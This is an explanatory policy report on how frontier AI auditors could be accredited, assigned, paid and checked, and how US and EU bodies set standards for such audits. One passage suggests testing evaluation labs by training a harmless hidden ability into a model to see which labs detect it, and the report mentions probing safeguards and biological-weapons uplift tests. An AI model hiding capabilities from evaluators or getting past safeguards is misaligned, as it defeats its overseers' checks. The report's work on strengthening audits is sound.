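Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 does not show that a firm can get past a model's safeguards or judge a test for biological weapons. Illinois wants auditors with experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, and no accreditor currently vouches for that experience.

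Some private schemes approve their own auditors. The accounting firm Sensiba announced that it had provisional accreditation to audit AI agents against the AIUC-1 standard and would receive full accreditation after completing an audit under observation. This approach can supply auditors quickly, but the owner of a new standard wants companies to adopt it and so has a reason to approve auditors leniently.

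### NIST's own accreditation programme

NIST runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which covers about 630 laboratories, according to PolicyRisk's *Lab Cred Check* (2025). Their work includes measuring asbestos and testing body armour. NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* explains that the agency sets up a separate programme for each field in response to requests and demonstrated need. Each programme has specific standards and test methods.

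NVLAP appears to have no programme for AI models. Its closest programme is probably the one for biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. The AI Technology Evaluation that NIST launched in July 2026 doesn't fill the gap, because NIST runs those tests itself.

An audit firm or a government agency could ask NVLAP to start an AI programme, but NVLAP would then need test methods to judge the laboratories against. An asbestos laboratory can prove its competence by analysing a sample whose contents NVLAP already knows. No agreed equivalent exists for a laboratory that tests whether models help people make biological weapons. NIST could perhaps create one by training a harmless hidden ability into a model, sending the model to several laboratories and seeing which ones found it.

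The tests would also change often. NVLAP has some experience with this because its laboratories test health software against another department's rules. When those rules change, an accredited laboratory can update its scope by sending NIST a current list of key staff and a signed declaration that it can carry out the new tests. This is fast enough for AI, but NIST has to rely at first on the laboratory's own declaration.

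Laboratory accreditation would suit AI evaluations better than it would suit whole audits, because audits also check a company's conduct, which is closer to a certifier's work. An audit firm might therefore need its own accreditation and an accredited laboratory to run the tests.

### Three schemes that already depend on NIST

NIST has a part in approving encryption products, voting machines and the computer security of military contractors. The three schemes divide the work differently:

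| | Encryption | Voting machines | Military contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | NIST | A committee chaired by NIST's director drafts them, and the Election Assistance Commission adopts them | NIST writes them, and the Defense Department puts them in contracts |
| Who approves the assessors? | NIST, through NVLAP | The commission, on NIST's recommendation | The Cyber AB, a private non-profit |
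| Who decides whether the product or company passes? | NIST and its Canadian partner | The commission | The assessor |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The contractor |
| How many assessors are there? | About 20 laboratories | Two or three laboratories in recent years | More than 110 firms |

US agencies must protect sensitive data with certified cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting. A laboratory tests each module and sends its report to government reviewers, who check every report before issuing a certificate. Because the reviewers can reject a report, a manufacturer gains little from finding a lenient laboratory.

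The reviewers have also become a bottleneck. In recent years manufacturers have often waited more than a year for a decision. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw in an approved module, the new version may need another review, so an agency can have to choose between an approved version with a known flaw and a safer, unapproved one. A review that takes a year would be useless for frontier models, which developers replace within months. Government reviewers could avoid such a queue by checking a sample of AI audit reports after the models' release, though they would then catch some bad audits late.

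Congress set up the accreditation scheme for laboratories that test voting machines in 2002. It is the closest match to frontier AI, since a handful of manufacturers supply most American voting machines and very few laboratories test them. Accreditation has caught at least one serious problem. In 2006 the Election Assistance Commission withheld approval from Ciber, a laboratory that had tested most of the country's electronic voting machines, because Ciber couldn't show that it had done all the required tests.

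Being that strict is harder when only two laboratories are left, because if the commission removed one, every manufacturer would depend on the other. The scheme is also slow. The commission adopted its current guidelines in February 2021 and didn't certify the first machine under them until 2025.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information. They must meet 110 security requirements from NIST SP 800-171. An assessor firm must complete 12 steps before it can assess contractors (DoD Inspector General, 2025). The Cyber AB authorises the firms, while ISACA, a professional association, certifies individual assessors.

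The assessor issues the certificate, so contractors don't have to wait for a government reviewer. This helped the scheme grow. The Cyber AB (2026) reported in August that about 2,000 contractors had obtained certificates since early 2025 and that more than 1,100 people had qualified as assessors. By then the Defense Department had suspended the next phase.

### Why the Pentagon paused its audits

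The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, had planned to require outside assessments much more widely from 10 November 2026. On 13 July it suspended that phase and set up a task force to review the programme. Contractors still have to assess themselves, and government staff assess a selected few.

The main complaint was cost. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800. The assessor's fee is probably less than a tenth of that. PreVeil, which sells security software to contractors, puts it at $30,000 to $50,000 in its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal*. Much of the rest is spent on meeting the requirements. The Cyber AB, which also had to meet them, listed outside IT services, special software licences, paperwork and a practice assessment among its biggest burdens.

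Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also blamed "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to MeriTalk. The evidence for a shortage is mixed. In May, experts told ExecutiveGov that the 103 firms then authorised were too few and that waits were long. KLC Consulting, an assessor, says in *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* that it is taking bookings well into 2027. But ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* puts February's total at 125 certifications, against capacity for 1,496. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026) argues that too few contractors had prepared well enough to pass.

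All these companies sell services to contractors, so none is a neutral source. ISI's estimate implies capacity for about 18,000 certifications a year, slightly more than the 16,000 that KLC expects in the busiest years. If both are right, there would be enough assessors on average, and long queues would form mainly when many contractors applied at once. Illinois's law may cause a small rush of this kind, because every developer it covers will need its first audit in 2028.

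A pause also hurts the assessors, who had hired and trained people because the government said it would require their services. The Cyber AB warned that the network of assessors and trainers would not survive another long break. In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, alleging that the department had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). A firm thinking of hiring biologists and hackers for the Illinois audits faces a similar risk, because Congress could override the state's law before the first audit begins.

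The department received more than 1,100 responses to a public request for comments, and over half favoured the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies wanted the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time, a weakness yearly AI audits would share. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

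The Cyber AB argued that self-assessment had already failed, as would be expected of an organization whose work depends on outside assessments. It was more persuasive in admitting that its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the outside checks that followed. It explained that IT staff are reluctant to report failures to their bosses, who may see the failures as poor performance. A developer's safety team could feel the same pressure shortly before a release.

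### When the audited company pays

In all three schemes, as in Illinois, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditors visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

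The safeguards were good on paper. Each audit team needed qualified members, and the regulator recertified it every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while the tests at a typical textile factory cost around $800, so some auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

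The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor about $900 from a central fund, whatever the result.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
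- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks on factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

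Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the experiment.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the reformed group than under the old system. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings.

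Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because honest audits gave factories a reason to clean up only where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

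The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth about $7,300.

### Would the reforms work for a handful of AI developers?

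Duflo and colleagues believed that every market for outside audits has this conflict of interest, but they warned that their exact results might not apply elsewhere. Frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in several important ways.

The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. Suppose that frontier AI has five developers and four qualified auditors. If a developer has recently bought advice from two of the auditors, only two are left to audit it. A developer could even hire the strictest auditor as a consultant just to disqualify that auditor. The body assigning the auditors could prevent this by requiring them to give up consulting for frontier developers, but some might prefer to give up auditing instead.

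Assigning auditors at random every year would also waste effort, because an auditor may need months to understand how a developer works. The researchers suggested longer assignments in complex settings. A three-year term, for example, would give the auditor more time to use that knowledge while still preventing the developer from dismissing an auditor over a bad report.

A 20% chance of a recheck is much weaker when there are few audits. An auditor in Gujarat who made 30 visits, each with an independent one-in-five chance of a recheck, would have escaped all rechecks with a probability of:

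0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 800

If each audit independently had a 20% chance of being rechecked, an AI auditor with two clients would have a 64% chance (0.8²) of escaping any recheck. Rechecking part of every audit would fix this. If each audit cost $1 million and the recheckers repeated a fifth of the work, covering all five developers would cost about $1 million a year.

Someone qualified and independent would have to do the rechecking. The engineering colleges that did this in Gujarat were certified to audit a different class of factory, so they weren't competing for the same clients. University researchers could do the same for AI if the law gave them access. NIST's testing centre has the expertise, but it gets its access through voluntary agreements and might hesitate to embarrass a developer that could end its agreement.

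Rechecks also work best on facts. Two auditors can check whether a developer tested its fifth model before release, just as two laboratories can measure the same chimney and compare the numbers. But the auditors may disagree in good faith about whether the safeguards were adequate, and an accuracy bonus would reward them for guessing what the rechecker would think. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for reforming compliance audits than for reforming judgements about whether a model is safe enough.

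Having few auditors could help in one respect, because a well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal than one of 42 obscure ones. Duflo and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought recent American history showed that even very concentrated audit markets need regulatory oversight to keep audit reports reliable.

### The proposal for a clearinghouse

On 28 September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal body to approve AI auditors and assign them to audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) recommends a clearinghouse that puts AI audit firms under direct government oversight, formal accreditation with minimum standards, steady funding to help new audit firms enter the market, and neutral assignment of auditors. Fees that AI companies opted into paying would fund the audits.

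This resembles the Gujarat reforms in that developers would no longer choose their auditors and payment would go through a third party. Accreditation alone would have been a much weaker reform, since Gujarat already had certified auditors. Helping new firms also makes sense for AI, because assigning auditors can't do much if only two or three firms qualify.

Government oversight could and should include rechecking the auditors' work, although this is not one of the four recommendations. Duflo and colleagues thought that without monitoring, auditors could simply pocket a higher fee or share it with the client. A frontier developer could offer an assigned auditor something more valuable than a bribe, such as a well-paid job after the audit, so the clearinghouse would need rules on such offers too.

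The opt-in fee looks like the biggest weakness. Factories in the experiment had to use the auditor they were assigned, and a factory that submitted no audit risked closure. If AI developers can choose whether to join, the careful ones may join while those with the most to hide stay out. A developer could also leave after a bad report. With five members paying $2 million each, one departure would cost the clearinghouse a fifth of its income, so it might hesitate to assign a strict auditor to an unhappy member.

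Garcia and Siegel Singh favor private auditors under federal oversight partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same influence. A President who wanted more lenient audits could try to install officials who would approve lenient auditors, and those officials' decisions would affect every audit in the system. Public accreditation rules and random assignment of auditors would make such interference easier to spot.

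Illinois could make the clearinghouse much harder to avoid by accepting only audits from firms the clearinghouse assigned, but the state would have to amend its law to do this.

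## How does the United States choose its standard-setting bodies?

For most subjects, the United States government doesn't choose a standard-setting body. Private organisations decide which standards to write, and an agency that needs a standard adopts one of theirs if it is suitable. Congress has sometimes given one body a special status, as it has for accounting. It hasn't done so for AI audits, and no private body has yet written an audit standard that an agency could adopt as it stands.

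### Private bodies write and agencies adopt

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* legally required federal agencies to prefer private standards, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already told them to do. Under section 12(d), agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may use something else if the private standard conflicts with the law or is impractical, but its head must explain why to OMB. Agencies must also consult these bodies, and take part in their work when it serves the public interest and they can afford it.

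This saves the government from repeating work that industry engineers have already done. It also helps suppliers. A manufacturer needs only one design if the Army and a hardware chain buy ladders made to the same standard.

The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) gives agencies detailed instructions. An agency assesses each standard separately and considers several factors, including how much it protects the public, how clear it is, what it costs to follow and whether the agency could enforce it. Agencies that adopt a private standard keep control over safety because they still determine "the level of acceptable risk". A private body could therefore write the test methods for AI models and leave the limits to a regulator, which is how NTIA wanted to divide the work in 2024.

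The preference for private standards is weaker when none exists. An agency may then write its own, ask whether private bodies are interested in writing one, or run an open drafting process, so neither the Act nor the circular would stop a federal agency from writing AI audit criteria now. But if a private body is likely to publish a suitable standard in time, OMB tells agencies to join that work instead of starting their own. A group of AI developers could use this to argue that an agency should wait for a standard the group had just begun.

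Some parts of an audit standard may fall outside the policy, since OMB's definition of a standard excludes "professional standards of personal conduct". A rule on how to sample test records would probably count as a technical standard, while a ban on auditors owning shares in a developer might not. The policy binds only federal agencies, so Illinois could adopt any standard it chose.

### Five tests of a fair process

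Under the circular, a voluntary consensus standards body must have a process with five features:

- **Openness:** interested parties can take part on fair terms and see how the work is done.
- **Balance:** a broad range of parties has a meaningful role, and no single interest dominates.
- **Due process:** the body publishes its procedures, gives people notice and time to review drafts, and resolves conflicts fairly.
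- **Appeal:** someone impartial hears complaints about the procedure.
- **Consensus:** members reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fairly considering objections.

A standard can pass all five tests and still be too weak. The right of appeal, for example, covers procedure. A biologist who objected that an AI standard tolerated too much risk would have grounds for an appeal if the committee had ignored the objection, but not if it had considered the objection and voted against it.

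An agency may also use a standard from a body that fails the tests if no suitable consensus standard exists. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, would have difficulty showing balance if it wrote an audit standard alone. But OMB treats balance as one factor to weigh, so an agency could still adopt that standard.

Failing the tests can also create legal trouble, because competitors who agree on a standard may break antitrust law. Congress gave standards bodies some protection in 2004, but only if their procedures had the same five features. Competition Policy International (2019) describes a case relevant to AI developers, in which NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members included companies that sold such software. NSS alleged that they had agreed to shun testers who didn't follow AMTSO's testing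 standard. AMTSO and its member Symantec cited the 2004 law in asking the court to dismiss the claim that the alleged agreement was automatically illegal. In June 2019 the Justice Department intervened to argue that AMTSO might not qualify for the protection.

NSS later dropped the suit, so the court never settled the point. But if AI developers jointly wrote an audit standard and refused to hire auditors who used a different one, an excluded auditor could make a similar claim.

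### What ANSI and NIST do

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits more than 200 organisations to write standards but doesn't write any itself. One of them is UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard for power strips. ANSI's subsidiary ANAB accredits certifiers such as Schellman.

ANSI judges standards developers against its Essential Requirements, which largely overlap with OMB's five tests. When OMB proposed revising the circular, ANSI said that a body meeting them would also meet OMB's requirements, according to Essential Patent Blog.

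For a safety standard, ANSI normally expects no single interest group to hold more than a third of the committee's seats. Approval normally takes two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Suppose a committee on AI audits has ten members from developers, ten from audit firms, and ten from universities, unions and campaign groups. If all 30 vote and only the developers object, the standard passes with exactly two-thirds. If any of the other 20 misses the vote, the developers can block the standard, because 19 votes out of 29 is only 65.5%.

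The committee's balance also depends on how it classifies its members. A consultancy that earned most of its income from developers might be classified as an audit firm, and its vote could give the developers a veto even when every member attends.

NIST is responsible for coordinating federal, state and local standards work with the private sector, to avoid needless duplication. Because that role covers the states, NIST presumably wouldn't need a new law to bring officials from Illinois, California and New York together to discuss AI audits, but it couldn't make them agree.

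NIST also coordinates the federal government's work on AI standards, and in April 2021 it gained a working group of agencies to help. In March 2022, NIST's *A Report to Congress* described what agencies had said about their involvement. Nearly all thought AI was relevant to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards was "minimal". Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources. Those answers are old, but the problem is likely to persist because agencies need staff to make much use of a seat on a standards committee.

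### Three routes to official authority

A private standard usually gains legal force in one of three ways:

| Route | Example | What happens when the private body changes its text |
|---|---|---|
| An agency adopts a standard | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor owners to follow named editions of an engineering society's code | The old edition applies until the agency adopts the new one |
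| An agency recognises a body under tests set by Congress | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) | The new text generally counts without a separate vote by the agency |
| Congress writes a body into law | The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority proposes doping and safety rules for thoroughbred racing | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must approve the change |

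Adopting a standard gives the agency the most control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, can accept most of a new edition and attach conditions to the parts it distrusts. But adopted standards go out of date, and OMB asks agencies to review them only every three to five years unless something urgent comes up. An agency regulating AI on that schedule could still be requiring tests years after every model could pass them.

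Recognizing a standard-setting body keeps standards more current, because the agency approves the body once and then mostly relies on it. The agency therefore needs to be more careful about which body it approves and who funds that body.

### How the SEC recognises an accounting board

Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish accounts that follow generally accepted accounting principles. The SEC has the legal power to write these principles itself, but it has relied on private bodies since the 1930s and on FASB since 1973.

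After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set conditions for this arrangement in section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. (The same law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditing the accounts.) The SEC may recognise a body's principles as "generally accepted" if the body:

- is private;
- has trustees who serve the public interest, most of whom haven't been associated with a registered accounting firm in the past two years;
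- gets its funding as section 109 of the Act provides;
- can vote promptly, by majority, on changes to deal with new problems;
- considers the need to keep its standards current, and whether they should match international ones.

The SEC must also find that the body can improve financial reporting and investor protection. In April 2003, the SEC found that FASB and its parent foundation met the conditions.

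FASB had previously depended partly on donations from accounting firms and companies, which had an interest in its decisions. Under section 109, listed companies pay a compulsory fee in proportion to their market value, so a company that dislikes a proposed accounting rule can't withhold its share. The SEC reviews the fee every year.

Illinois's audit law has no equivalent provisions on who decides which standards are "generally accepted". To copy the accounting model, a legislature would have to name an official to recognise an AI standards body, set conditions for the body and arrange a fee. The fee would be harder to spread, because there are thousands of listed companies but only a handful of frontier developers. One developer might pay a third of the budget. A compulsory fee would at least stop that developer from threatening to leave, as it could under the opt-in clearinghouse that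 Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed.

The rule on trustees would also need to change. Section 108 limits the influence of accounting firms but not of the companies they audit. An AI version modelled on it too closely would prevent auditors from dominating the trustees but allow developers' employees to do so.

### How much power may a private body hold?

The Constitution limits Congress's ability to give power to private bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the limit to two Supreme Court cases about coal.

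In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers agree on wages and hours that would bind smaller producers. The justices objected that Congress had given power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would control. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

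The main recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the contribution rate each quarter by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue. In the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2%, so a company expecting $100 million of covered revenue owed $25.2 million. A private non-profit prepares the projections, and the FCC reviews them before setting the rate.

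Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the non-profit was really in charge because the FCC rubber-stamped its figures. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it is enough if private recommendations can't take effect without an agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given". The FCC also appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures.

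Under this rule, a private committee could write an entire AI audit standard, provided that a federal official had to approve it before it became binding. The official could approve every draft unchanged, so the rule is fairly easy to satisfy but is a poor guarantee that anyone in government has read the standard critically.

Giving a private body the power to enforce rules is riskier, and federal appeals courts disagree about how much enforcement power is allowed. The horse-racing authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue people without asking the FTC first. The Fifth Circuit held that this made the authority, not the FTC, the real enforcer. The FTC could review a fine afterwards, but the judges thought that was too late, since the penalty might already have taken effect and the accused might have settled. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law, partly because the FTC could write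 rules requiring the authority to get permission. It was also considering a challenge to the whole law, which could succeed only if no application of it was valid. By 8 September 2026, parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court for review.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would assess a developer and make recommendations, but only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. This arrangement looks much closer to the coal boards of 1940 than to the racing authority. If Congress amended the bill to let verifiers block a release themselves, a developer would have a stronger case against the Act.

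Recognizing a private standard-setter, as the SEC does with FASB in accounting, falls somewhere in between. FASB's new principles generally take effect without an SEC vote on each one, though the SEC can override them. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this arrangement is constitutional. An AI law could avoid that question by requiring an official to approve each new version of the standard, though this would add some delay. The FCC gives this kind of approval every quarter, but its task is mostly arithmetic, and a binding audit rule would normally also need a public comment period.

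A powerful body could face a different challenge even if Congress calls it private. Courts decide for themselves whether such a body is part of the government, as the Supreme Court did when it held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was governmental for constitutional purposes. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that when Congress gives government power to a private body, its directors must be appointed like federal officers. For the most senior posts, that normally means nomination by the President and a Senate vote. An AI standards body whose trustees chose their own successors couldn't meet that requirement. If Berry is right, the safest course for such a body is to advise and leave every binding decision to a government official.

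These cases are mainly about federal power. Illinois would have to consider its own constitution as well as the federal guarantee of due process before it made a private AI standard binding.

### The international AI committee

Much of the formal work on AI standards takes place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee that ISO and IEC set up in 2017. ANSI provides its secretariat. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and is working on documents about testing AI systems.

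Only countries vote in SC 42, and the United States has one vote among about 40. American experts work out the national position in a committee run by INCITS, an ANSI-accredited body that belongs to a technology trade association. A draft normally needs two-thirds of the votes from participating countries, with no more than a quarter of all votes against it. If 40 countries voted, 11 could block a draft, so the United States would need ten allies to do so. NIST's testing centre is charged with helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards, which under these rules depends mostly on persuading other countries.

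China is putting a lot of effort into the same work. Its market regulator said on 24 November 2026 that China was leading the development of 29 basic AI standards at ISO and IEC and coordinating work on 49 more for particular industries (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). The regulator organises leading companies and research institutes to do this, whereas American companies mostly decide for themselves whether to send anyone. Leading a project gives a country influence over the first draft, but other members can still change it or vote it down, so the figure of 29 is a better measure of China's activity than of its control.

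For an auditor of frontier developers, how soon a standard is finished may matter more than which country leads the work. An ISO standard typically takes about three years, so a committee that began work on an audit standard in December 2026 would finish around the end of 2029. By then, Illinois auditors would be preparing their third round of reports.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to shorten this process by writing the first version itself. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to produce "zero drafts", which are thorough drafts of standards that it will submit to private bodies as proposals. Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, explains in the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people had repeatedly told the agency they needed some AI standards as soon as possible and a much wider range of experts to help write them. Doing both is hard because consulting more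 people usually takes longer.

For each topic, NIST publishes an outline or concept paper, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it. People can comment by email or invite NIST to a listening session, without joining a standards body. NIST then hands the text to a private body, which develops it further through its usual procedures.

NIST chose two topics from an initial list of four. One of the resulting drafts covers how developers should describe their models and datasets to the public. NIST released it in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Its templates are meant to make such documents comparable, which would help an auditor see at once which items a developer had left out.

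The other standard covers testing and evaluation, and is closer to an audit standard. NIST published a detailed outline in 2025, but had not released a full draft by 30 July 2026. It plans a general framework for organising tests around an organisation's own requirements. NIST expressly leaves out specific testing methods, so even the finished standard wouldn't give an auditor a method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons.

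The project's first full draft took about 16 months, which isn't especially quick. If NIST submitted the testing draft to an international committee in January 2027 and the committee took the usual three years, the standard would come out in January 2030. A good first draft should save some of that time. An ANSI-accredited American body might also work faster, because it wouldn't need dozens of countries to agree.

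NIST could write a zero draft of an audit protocol under the same process. It has asked the public to suggest more topics in case the pilot continues, and says that topics should be mature enough to standardise. Rules on sampling records or checking that the released version of a model is the one that was tested would probably qualify, but a limit on acceptable catastrophic risk probably wouldn't.

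### Who has the time and money to take part?

Standards committees rely mostly on experts whose employers pay for their time. If an AI researcher costs an employer $300,000 a year and spends a fifth of their time on a standard for three years, the employer spends $180,000, plus travel and membership fees. A frontier developer could easily afford to send several people, but sending one might use up most of a ten-person civil rights group's budget for AI work.

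Open rules don't solve this. Under the circular, an agency choosing a standard should consider whether fees or ways of working kept out small companies, public interest groups or the general public. But the agency makes that choice after the standard has been written, when there may be no alternative. Agencies can help earlier, since OMB allows them to support standards work with grants, staff, travel money and technical testing. At the rate above, a grant for three independent researchers to sit on an AI audit committee for three years would cost about $540,000. Brundage and colleagues expect a single audit at their moderate level to cost more than that.

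The zero drafts make it much cheaper to comment at the start. They are less useful to people who can't afford to stay involved, because NIST expects its drafts to change once a standards body takes them up. For example, a union could persuade NIST to include a rule on interviewing staff in private, but a committee on which the union had no seat could then remove it.

### Europe's request for AI standards

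The European Union chooses its standards bodies more directly. EU law recognises three, and in May 2023 the European Commission formally asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, then a bill. The request covered ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and how to check that a system complies. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the matching part of the law.

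The Commission wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to reach a formal public enquiry. The same month, the two bodies agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the rest, such as small drafting groups and skipping the final vote on a standard that had done well enough in the enquiry. In November the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026, partly because the standards weren't ready. Under the proposal, the rules would start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

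Several things slowed the work. The drafters began before legislators had settled the text of the AI Act. They couldn't simply copy ISO/IEC 42001, which helps an organisation manage risks in line with its own goals, because the AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. They also needed agreement among experts from many countries, most of whom had other jobs.

The European system has two features that the American one lacks. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and the EU helps pay for groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment to take part in standards work.

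Illinois could face a similar delay, because it has set a date for audits without asking anyone to write the standard. Europe had chosen who would write its standard, set a deadline and provided a fallback, and it still had to consider moving the date. The American system might be quicker for a narrow standard, because a private body can start without waiting for a government request.

The European standards won't help Illinois's auditors much, because the Commission's request covered high-risk systems and not the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. For general-purpose models, the Commission used a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, took comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups, and finished in July 2025 after about ten months. They were much faster than CEN and CENELEC, partly because they consulted these groups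 but didn't need them to agree.

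## How are standard-setting bodies held to account?

Outsiders can criticise a standard-setting body in many ways but have few ways to make it change a standard. Congress can cut a federal body's budget, and courts can strike down binding rules, but courts usually don't review voluntary guidance like NIST's. In 2006, despite earlier warnings from researchers, NIST published a security algorithm that probably contained a secret weakness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees financial auditors, has stronger legal duties than NIST, but the government still replaced most of its members in 2025 and 2026.

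### Eight checks and their limits

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Errors and costs that outsiders can see in a draft | Anything the drafters left out; they can also reject a correct objection |
| Published reasons | Weak arguments and ignored objections | Pressure that officials don't mention |
| Appeals | Breaches of procedure | A weak standard that went through the right procedure |
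| Advisory committees | Poor processes and gaps in expertise | Day-to-day decisions between meetings |
| Inspectors general | Fraud, waste and conflicts of interest | A bad technical choice that staff made honestly |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Failure to do what Congress asked | Problems nobody has asked it to study |
| Congressional control of money | A programme that Congress dislikes | One bad clause in a long document |
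| Courts | Binding rules that exceed the law or lack good reasons | Most voluntary guidance |

Agencies that write binding rules must normally answer significant public comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. NIST follows this procedure for its mandatory federal security standards, though the law doesn't require it to, according to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. NIST has no such duty for voluntary AI guidelines.

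NIST's director appoints the members of that committee, which can advise the agency but not overrule it. The committee's newest member in June 2026 was a vice president of SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company, according to *NIST Organizational Updates* (Boeckl, 2026).

NIST also offers a limited appeal. A law passed in 2000 lets people affected by an error in a federal agency's published information ask for a correction, and appeal if the agency refuses. A biologist could use this process to get a wrong figure corrected in a guide to uplift trials, but probably not to make NIST recommend larger trials.

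Inspectors general and the GAO can investigate and publish their findings, but neither can rewrite a standard. Members of Congress can also ask questions. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let NIST's testing centre publish its research where possible (Budd, 2026). In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to explain the centre's leadership changes and blocked reports (Khanna, 2026). Neither letter required an answer. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party usually decides whether it does.

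Someone who challenges an agency's document in court generally has to show that it is a final decision with legal consequences. A voluntary guideline usually has no legal consequences. Suppose NIST published a weak guide to testing for biological weapons and every auditor in Illinois adopted it. A campaign group that sued NIST would probably lose before the judge considered the guide's quality. The group would have a better chance if an official made the guide binding, because it could then challenge that official's decision.

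### How Dual_EC_DRBG got into a NIST standard

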